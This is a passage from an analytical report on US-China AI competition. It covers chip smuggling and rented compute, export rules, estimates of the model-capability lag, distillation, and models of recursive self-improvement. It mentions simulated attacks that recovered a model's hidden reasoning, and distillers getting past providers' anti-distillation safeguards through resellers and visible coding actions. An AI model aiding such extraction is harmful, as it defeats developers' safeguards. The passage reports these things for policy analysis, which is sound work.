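The result also depends on what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80% and says the evidence isn't enough to determine the true share.

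ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 is lower than Epoch AI's because it assumes that fewer chips were smuggled and that they were less powerful. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 smuggled chips, while ChinaTalk estimates 378,000. Epoch AI also thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

These estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the same work. That 2024 estimate ranged from 20,000 to 800,000 chips for a single year. New evidence can also change the results substantially. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

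Chinese public tenders provide more direct but much narrower evidence. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract from a state research institute that included four A100s, which the United States has restricted since October 2022. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. A tender like this shows that state-linked institutions still want American chips, but it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled these four, since China could buy A100s legally before the restriction.

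### Renting chips abroad

The October 2023 rule also required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. But it didn't specify whether a supplier could send chips to, for example, a Malaysian data centre that rented computing power to a Chinese company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but apparently could rent them, and Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers.

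In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most of these countries could import. It required licences for the most advanced chips worldwide but set no quantity limit for 18 close allies. Countries that were neither close allies nor under a US arms embargo would each have had a default allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance", according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, and the allowance equals about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

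Dropping the Diffusion Rule left renting unrestricted in practice. It also left companies asking whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, because the rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to receive chips, but the guidance did not stop it from renting them from someone else.

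ChinaTalk's April estimate of rented compute is its least certain. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, assigned ranges to data centres elsewhere, and then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered deals. The potential supply is large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies anywhere could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025.

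Rented chips matter more for frontier models than their share of China's total compute suggests, because they are often newer and sit in larger clusters. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models. That third was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

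Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the developers' distance matters much less. In April, ChinaTalk had still thought that latency would probably prevent such runs.

IFP expected rented compute to be China's fastest-growing source. In October, it forecast a rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027, which would account for over 40% of the growth in China's total compute. The US government restricted these rentals a month later.

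### The November 2026 rule

BIS published the new rule on November 19, 2026. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent for frontier work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work and covers access through intermediaries. Suppliers must also check who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre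 can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. Data centres that rent significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or drop those customers.

BIS also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates are subject to a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

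The largest exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. This could matter a great deal in Johor, Malaysia, where three sites hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs two of those sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance according to ChinaTalk. ByteDance also builds frontier models. An inspector would have to establish whether a cluster was ranking videos or training a model, which the chips alone wouldn't show.

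ChinaTalk also points out that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. BIS will review licence applications case by case, but it hasn't said what would count for or against them. Operators in Southeast Asia expect licences to be hard to get, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint.

BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited suppliers from providing chips for this kind of renting. National Law Review mocks this claim as presenting a new restriction as an old one. If BIS is right, companies that thought they were using a legal route may have broken the rules for three years.

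*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. Mint reported that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after his removal. ChinaTalk wrote that US authorities had confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

### Who enforces the controls

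In 2025, the United States had eight export-control officers at its embassies to check on chips around the world, and only one covered Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the budget.

Even 20 officers is few for an industry with more than $30 billion of investment in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. But the officers don't have to discover everything themselves, because data centres have a reason to cooperate. The US government can put them on a trade blacklist and stop them from buying more chips. Some operators had also written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed. Three sites in Johor are also easier to watch than hundreds of small dealers.

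Inspections can still fail. According to an indictment, one company deceived a visiting officer about servers it had sent to China. ChinaTalk is more concerned about political will, and questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule now that Huang is back at Nvidia.

Under strict enforcement, operators that rent chips to Chinese companies may find American customers instead, which would add to American compute as well as reducing China's. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. But people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some smaller firms with only Chinese customers might smuggle their chips into China. Those chips would stay in China's total, but would count as smuggled rather than rented in the table.

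IFP made its forecast of 8.8 million H100-equivalents for 2027 before the rule existed. Without rented compute, it would fall to 6 million, which is still more than China has now. If some of the chips ended up in China, the total would be higher.

### Whether "millions of chips" was the right test

On these figures, China has passed Amodei's threshold but has not reached parity. It would have about 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 even without smuggled or rented chips. Chinese-made chips alone total 1.7 million, which weakens the premise that China can get millions of chips only from abroad. Yet researchers in both countries estimate that American models are about six months ahead, according to Mint.

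Amodei may have meant millions of first-rate chips held by one company trying to build extremely powerful AI. No Chinese company seems to have that many. China's stock consists of different kinds of chips in different places, divided among several large companies, governments and universities. Its individual data centres are also smaller. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. On this reading, Amodei's threshold could still be right, but it shouldn't be compared with a national total like 4.6 million.

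The ratio of Chinese to American compute is more informative than China's total. China's compute could nearly double in 2027, and its relative position would still get worse if American compute more than doubled. American supply is growing fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about twice what IFP expects all Chinese chipmakers to produce in all of 2026.

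The ratio could be five to one or 16 to one, depending on whether it compares the total stock of compute or only the compute used for training. Training compute is a better guide to which country will have the best models, and so is the amount of compute that each leading developer has. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. China's largest technology companies have more to spend than those two, so this comparison probably overstates the typical gap.

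It is also unclear how much of the ratio is due to export controls. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", but American companies would probably have more compute even without them. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for China's major technology companies. This spending ratio of more than seven to one is larger than the ratio between the two countries' total stocks of compute.

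However, the controls affect spending, because companies can't buy chips that nobody may sell them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have added almost as much compute as China's entire rented supply. So at least some Chinese companies want far more chips than they can get, even while other Chinese data centres are partly idle.

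## Lead time: how many months a computing advantage buys

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training, and a simple calculation suggests that this should give them a lead of about a year. Whether tighter controls could lengthen the lead depends largely on why the actual lead is so much shorter.

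### How researchers measure the lag

Nobody can observe the full lead time until the follower reaches the leader's current level. Researchers therefore usually measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The blogger scaling01 calls the first measure the forward-looking gap and the second the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two gaps are equal if both countries improve at the same steady pace. If Chinese progress slows, the forward-looking gap grows at once, but the backward-looking gap grows only later.

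Epoch AI applies the backward-looking method to its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For each day, its researchers take the best Chinese score and find the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

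With this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. A comparison made just after a big Chinese release will therefore look much better for China than one made just before.

The scores are also uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored about 145, but Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 140 to 153. The bottom of that range is below OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and the top is above GPT-5, from August 2025. So on this index, Qwen3-Max could have been anywhere from eight months behind the best American models to level with them.

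### Current estimates

Heffernan reports that in October 2026 IFP used Epoch AI's index to put the lag at about 6.5 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI report that found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, an expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated the lag at six to eight months.

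A lower estimate comes from Epoch AI, which found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this gap is indirect evidence of China's lag, although some open-weight models come from other countries.

A few months can make a large difference because AI changes so quickly. Heffernan reports that a joint US-UK assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest American models. That gap is compatible with a lag of six to eight months if the American models improved a great deal in that time.

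Estimates of the gap in percentages can give a very different impression from estimates in months. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%", citing Stanford University's AI Index. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores has little meaning. On the usual scale for these rankings, a difference of 39 points means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. People can also like two models' answers equally well even if only one of the models could complete a difficult project.

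### What a lag in months leaves out

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Its author therefore adds about two months to the lead, but this is a personal estimate that outsiders can't easily check.

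Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them equally good at other work. In its April 2026 essay on compute-poor developers, Epoch AI warned that distilled models may be especially prone to this. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than the larger originals at tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. If Chinese developers rely more on distillation, their models may be further behind in ordinary use than their scores suggest.

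Even an accurate estimate of the lag between two countries' models doesn't measure how much each country can use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees. A country with ten times as much compute can run about ten times as many of them, even if both countries' systems are equally capable. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes China's shortage of compute for running models in 2025. Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 model was extremely slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Open weights help somewhat because foreign companies with better hardware can run Chinese models for customers, but this doesn't give China's own factories and ministries more chips.

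For some dangers, the lag matters less than the follower's absolute ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. A better American model doesn't remove this danger, although it may help defenders release fixes faster.

### The lag that compute alone would produce

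A simple model shows how a ratio of compute becomes a number of months. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's effective compute, and both countries' effective compute grows *g*-fold each year. The follower will reach the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown *R*-fold. After *L* years it has grown *g*^*L*-fold, so *g*^*L* = *R*, which gives:

*L* = ln *R* / ln *g*

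Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so *g* is 15. With *R* at 16, the lag is ln 16 / ln 15 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of *R*, it is fairly insensitive to the number of chips. Doubling the American advantage from 16 to 32 would add only about three months.

IFP also started from a 16-fold advantage and estimated that it should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. The two results are close because both are based on similar growth in effective compute. IFP's figure implies growth of about 13-fold a year.

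The formula relies on several assumptions:

- Both countries' effective compute grows at the same rate.
- Capability depends only on effective compute.
- Chinese developers have the same algorithms as American ones at any given time.
- The ratio describes the compute that the best developers in each country can use to build their best models.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), focuses on how many chips a developer can devote to a single frontier model. A country could have many chips and still concentrate too few of them in one place. The 16-fold ratio is better than a comparison of national totals because it covers training, but it doesn't describe any particular pair of companies.

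The length of the lead depends as much on the growth rate as on the ratio. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers devote a larger share of their chips to training or run them for longer. If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, *g* would be 7.5, and the same 16-fold advantage would give a lead of almost 17 months.

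Slower growth lengthens the lead because the follower needs more time to grow 16-fold. But it doesn't widen the capability gap between their models, which depends on *R*, and *R* is still 16.

### Testing the claim of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic says the United States could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the export controls and stopping distillation. The formula can be used to test each policy separately.

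IFP estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up about 2 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents. If they supply the same share of its training compute, losing all of them would raise *R* from 16 to about 28. IFP also estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13-month lag. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, because quadrupling their compute would reduce *R* from 16 to 4 and halve the lag.

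| Chinese developers' situation | *g* = 15 | *g* = 7.5 | *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present compute, with distillation | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| No smuggled or rented chips, with distillation | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Present compute, no distillation | 12 months | 17 months | 21 months |
| No smuggled or rented chips, no distillation | 15 months | 20 months | 25 months |

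With *g* at 15, both policies together produce a lead of about 15 months, which is within Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require *R* to rise from 28 to 225, so American compute would have to grow eight times as much as China's. If *g* were only 5, an *R* of 25 would be enough, but then the lag with distillation should already be about ten months, which is longer than most estimates. For the lag to be as short as those estimates, distillation would have to be worth more than a fourfold increase in chips.

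Anthropic's upper figure is also hard to reconcile with its forecast of "great acceleration" in AI. If progress speeds up in both countries, *g* rises and the same compute ratio gives a shorter lead. With *g* at 30, even the last row of the table would give a lead of only 12 months. Anthropic could still be right if AI speeds up research more in the United States than in China, but that is a separate argument from the one about chips.

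Allen's view in March 2025 was similar to the upper half of these results. According to Fortune (2025), he thought that even very strict controls could not realistically keep the United States more than a year or two ahead.

The table also assumes perfect enforcement. If China lost only its rented chips, which ChinaTalk estimates are a third of its compute suitable for frontier training, *R* would rise to 24, adding about two months to the lead with *g* at 15. The title of ChinaTalk's November article on rented chips gives a much larger figure, six months. The formula would give six months only if effective compute slightly more than doubled each year. But the formula may understate the damage, because rented chips are often in the largest and newest clusters.

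### Why Chinese models are closer than the formula predicts

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is probably the most valuable way for a developer to benefit from a leader's work, because it lets the follower skip some of the most expensive parts of training.

American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese developer can instead send questions to an American model, record its answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that the American company's servers produce these answers, which frees the Chinese developer's chips for other uses. Other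 Chinese developers can then distil the resulting model.

Experiments show that distillation can work very well. In one described by Hindustan Times, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on R1's answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

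These experiments mostly cover mathematics and science, where gains are easiest to see. Epoch AI found that the reduction in compute varied enormously between tests. It guessed that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. IFP's fourfold figure fits this estimate, though IFP drew on some of the same evidence from DeepSeek's R1.

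Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months to distill its models. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million messages over three months to Alibaba alone. ChinaTalk notes that an earlier campaign by MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. ChinaTalk also thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding.

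Chinese research papers confirm the practice, though on a much smaller scale. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. This doesn't prove that Chinese companies' leading models depend on the method.

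### Ideas, people and cheaper experiments

Chinese developers also benefit from knowing what has already worked. Epoch AI points out that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, sometimes with much less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

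The formula already assumes that both countries have the same algorithms, so shared ideas don't by themselves explain a shorter lag. They help by letting a follower skip experiments that would have failed and put more of its compute into the final model. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so the saving has limits.

Waiting can also reduce the cost of training materials. ChinaTalk notes that leading developers pay high prices for the newest data and reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Vendors often sell the same materials to more buyers at lower prices several months later.

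Talent is another possible explanation. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times, but many of them work in the United States. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Chinese companies have made important improvements in efficiency, but Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute discover better algorithms faster, because testing new ideas also takes compute.

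American companies can also copy Chinese improvements, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish many of their methods and models. This exchange of ideas reduces China's lag only if Chinese developers gain more from it than American companies do.

Catching up may also be getting easier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, found that open models caught up with the first closed model of each generation in half the time it had taken in the previous generation. But there have been only a few generations, and the result depends on the start and end points chosen. Epoch AI's index shows a roughly constant lag for open models, and Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between the United States and China may be widening.

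### How much of this is distillation

IFP estimates that distillation is worth 6.5 months, which is the whole difference between 13 months and the present lag. If that is right, talent, cheaper experiments and stolen secrets have not narrowed the gap, unless Chinese developers would otherwise be more than 13 months behind. ChinaTalk suspects that they would be, and that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gave Hindustan Times a similar estimate to IFP's, saying that the gap could almost double without distillation.

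Others think these estimates give distillation too much credit. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to begin teaching a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain how Chinese developers built such strong ones. Epoch AI makes the related point that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

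Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. China's embassy called accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models and used restricted chips "entirely unfounded", Heffernan reports. In July, Chinese regulators told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to the Reuters review. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

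Each side benefits if people believe its account. Anthropic and OpenAI want protection from cheaper rivals, while Chinese developers want credit for their work and access to American models. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which looks incriminating, but a model could also learn to do this from the many chatbot conversations on the internet.

ByteDance's behaviour is more informative. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation could help a company close the gap with the leader but would make it hard to overtake them. He would have had little reason to impose the ban if distillation were useless or nobody had considered it. Another motive mentioned in the newsletter was to avoid angering the White House.

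tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose separating China's home-grown capabilities from those that depend on the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. This is a useful distinction because policy can change the second group much faster. A lag of six months could conceal a much larger deficit if most of the catching up depends on access that American companies can withdraw.

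### Safeguards and the delays of November 2026

American companies began restricting that access more seriously in the second half of 2026. They now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data, and try to detect accounts that collect answers in bulk. Anthropic says its new measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

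Both results come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI's test covers only hidden reasoning. Users still receive the model's answers and code. ChinaTalk explains that they can also see many of the actions a coding model takes, since it edits files and runs tests on their computers. A Chinese developer can check whether the code works and train a model on the successful examples. Resellers outside the companies' control also sell access to Claude in China, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentives to distil.

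*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times on November 26, 2026, provided the first evidence that the restrictions were affecting release schedules. Two unnamed people said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai had still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on renting chips could delay it until early 2027 or later.

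Moonshot expected a longer delay. People familiar with its plans said the usual gap of about six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. The rule on rented chips had taken effect only a week earlier, and existing data centres had 90 days to comply.

If Moonshot's release interval did double from six months to a year, the average measured lag would grow by only about three months, provided each new model was as close to the frontier on its release date as before. This is because the average age of Moonshot's latest model would rise from three months to six. A better model from another Chinese company in the meantime would reduce the effect, since Epoch AI measures the best Chinese model from any developer.

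The story's evidence is thin. It relies on unnamed sources, and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. AI companies also often miss release dates for ordinary technical reasons. Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, the same week. It has 750 billion parameters, but the company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.ai has found a way to keep improving without its larger model.

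Tom's Hardware suggested after these reports that the lag could grow to nine months, without explaining the figure. The scores of new Chinese models in 2027 will be the best test. If distillation helps as much as IFP estimates and the safeguards hold, the lag on Epoch AI's index should grow well beyond seven months. If it doesn't, either Chinese developers have got around the safeguards or they never depended on distillation that heavily.

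## Snowballing: whether a short lead can become a lasting one

Anthropic expects a lead of six or seven months to grow, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its algorithms. AI models are also doing more of this research. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute therefore "compounds" into an advantage in algorithms, and then into a durable lead in AI.

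Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for example by using AI to write code, but no model can yet build its successor without human help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note on US technology controls, describes a dispute about what will happen if a model gains that ability. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the US has limited time to use its lead in compute before that happens. Others, including Jensen Huang, treat self-improvement as one more step in ordinary AI progress.

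### Three versions of the claim

People who expect a lead in AI to snowball may mean any of three things:

- The capability gap grows while lead time stays the same.
- Lead time itself grows.
- The leader uses a brief window to stop the follower from catching up.

The capability gap will grow if progress speeds up in both countries. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and AI research speeds up to ten times today's pace. Their lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace, which is longer than the time from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the end of 2026. Chinese developers would still reach each level only six months after the Americans if they could follow the same path at the same speed.

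Lead time grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader to make the same progress. Faster progress alone doesn't cause this, so something else has to slow the follower down, such as a shortage of chips or a lack of access to the leader's methods.

A six-month lead could be enough for a country to dominate its rival, even if the lead didn't last. The capability gap would have to become very large in that time, and the leader would have to be willing to use its advantage, for example to sabotage its rival's data centres. Whether better models would give the leader the military means to do so is a separate question.

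Most of the evidence for snowballing shows only that AI is speeding up AI research. By itself, this supports at most a growing capability gap, whereas Anthropic's phrase "durable lead" suggests that lead time will grow or at least last.

### A model of AI that does AI research

A simple model shows when research by AI keeps accelerating. Let *A* be the level of a country's software, so that doubling *A* halves the compute needed for a given result. Let *R* now stand for all the research the country has done so far. The two are related by

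*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research. When a country doubles its cumulative research, its software becomes 2.3 times as good if *r* is 1.2, twice as good if *r* is 1, and 1.7 times as good if *r* is 0.8.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Better software lets those chips do more research, so research accumulates in proportion to *A*:

d*R*/d*t* = *kA*

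Here *k* depends mainly on how much compute the country devotes to research. Together, the two equations give the growth rate of *A*:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *rkA*^((*r* − 1)/*r*)

Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^((*r* − 1)/*r*). This factor is about 1.12 if *r* is 1.2, so progress accelerates without new chips. If *r* is 0.8, the factor is about 0.84 and progress gradually slows. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

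In this model, each doubling of *A* doubles the amount of research the chips can do, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next doubling takes more research. Progress accelerates only if research capacity grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires.

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. If the first takes three months, the equations imply infinitely many doublings within about 27 months. Real software would reach some limit first, so the model can describe only part of the process.

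### Unequal compute and a head start

In this model, a head start alone never makes lead time grow. Suppose the United States and China have the same *k*, but the United States begins automated research six months earlier. China then follows the same curve six months behind, whatever the value of *r*.

The capability gap can still grow a great deal. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes three months, then when American software reaches 16 times its starting level, it is about six times as good as China's. When it reaches 256 times that level, it is about 14 times as good.

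The result is different if both countries start together but China has only half the *k*. China then takes twice as long to reach every level:

| Software level, relative to the start | US, *r* = 1.2 | China, *r* = 1.2 | US, *r* = 0.8 | China, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 11 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 16 months | 32 months |
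| 256 times | 17 months | 33 months | 48 months | 95 months |

The United States' lead time grows whether research is slowing down (*r* = 0.8) or accelerating (*r* = 1.2). It is the same in both cases at the first doubling, but at every later level it is longer when research is slowing down. With *r* at 0.8, China reaches the last level almost four years after the United States. With *r* at 1.2, China reaches it less than a year and a half after the United States, because China's own research accelerates too.

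Acceleration affects the capability gap more than the length of the lead. After about 17 months with *r* at 1.2, American software is at 256 times its starting level and China's is at 9 times. With *r* at 0.8, the figures on the same date are 18 and 5 times. So an *r* above 1 increases the capability advantage that a short lead brings, while unequal compute makes the lead longer.

The actual difference in compute is larger than two to one. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of export controls would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to 12-fold. Its estimates for 2030 range from threefold to 17-fold, depending on US policy and how many chips China can make.

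If *k* were proportional to compute, a sixfold advantage would let the United States reach in three months a level that China needed 18 months to reach. But ten times as many AI researchers working in parallel may not make discoveries ten times as fast. If *k* grew only with the square root of compute, China would need a little over seven months, and the lead at that level would be about four months instead of 15.

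How each country divides its chips also matters. Suppose the United States has 12 times as much compute but splits it equally among four companies that keep their methods secret, while China puts all of its compute into one laboratory. Each American company then has only three times as much as the Chinese laboratory. CSIS expects China to centralise its chips so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the American ones.

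The earlier lag formula assumed that both countries always have the same algorithms, while this example assumes that neither learns anything from the other. In reality, each would learn something from the other, and how much they learn largely determines how much the lead can snowball.

### Estimates of the return to research

The best-known case for *r* above 1 comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how quickly research has improved AI algorithms and concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips.

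*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends this work. In its model, the course of such an explosion depends on the return to research, the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and how far software is from its fundamental limits. The two papers' estimates of *r* aren't independent, because both draw heavily on the same 2024 study, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge.

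Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the return by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. They assume that both have tripled each year, which gives an *r* of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Because 1 is the threshold between acceleration and fading, a small error in either growth rate could change the conclusion.

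They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress. If research inputs tripled each year in every case, those estimates would imply quite different values of *r*:

| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Change in growth rate with each doubling of *A* |
|---|---|---|
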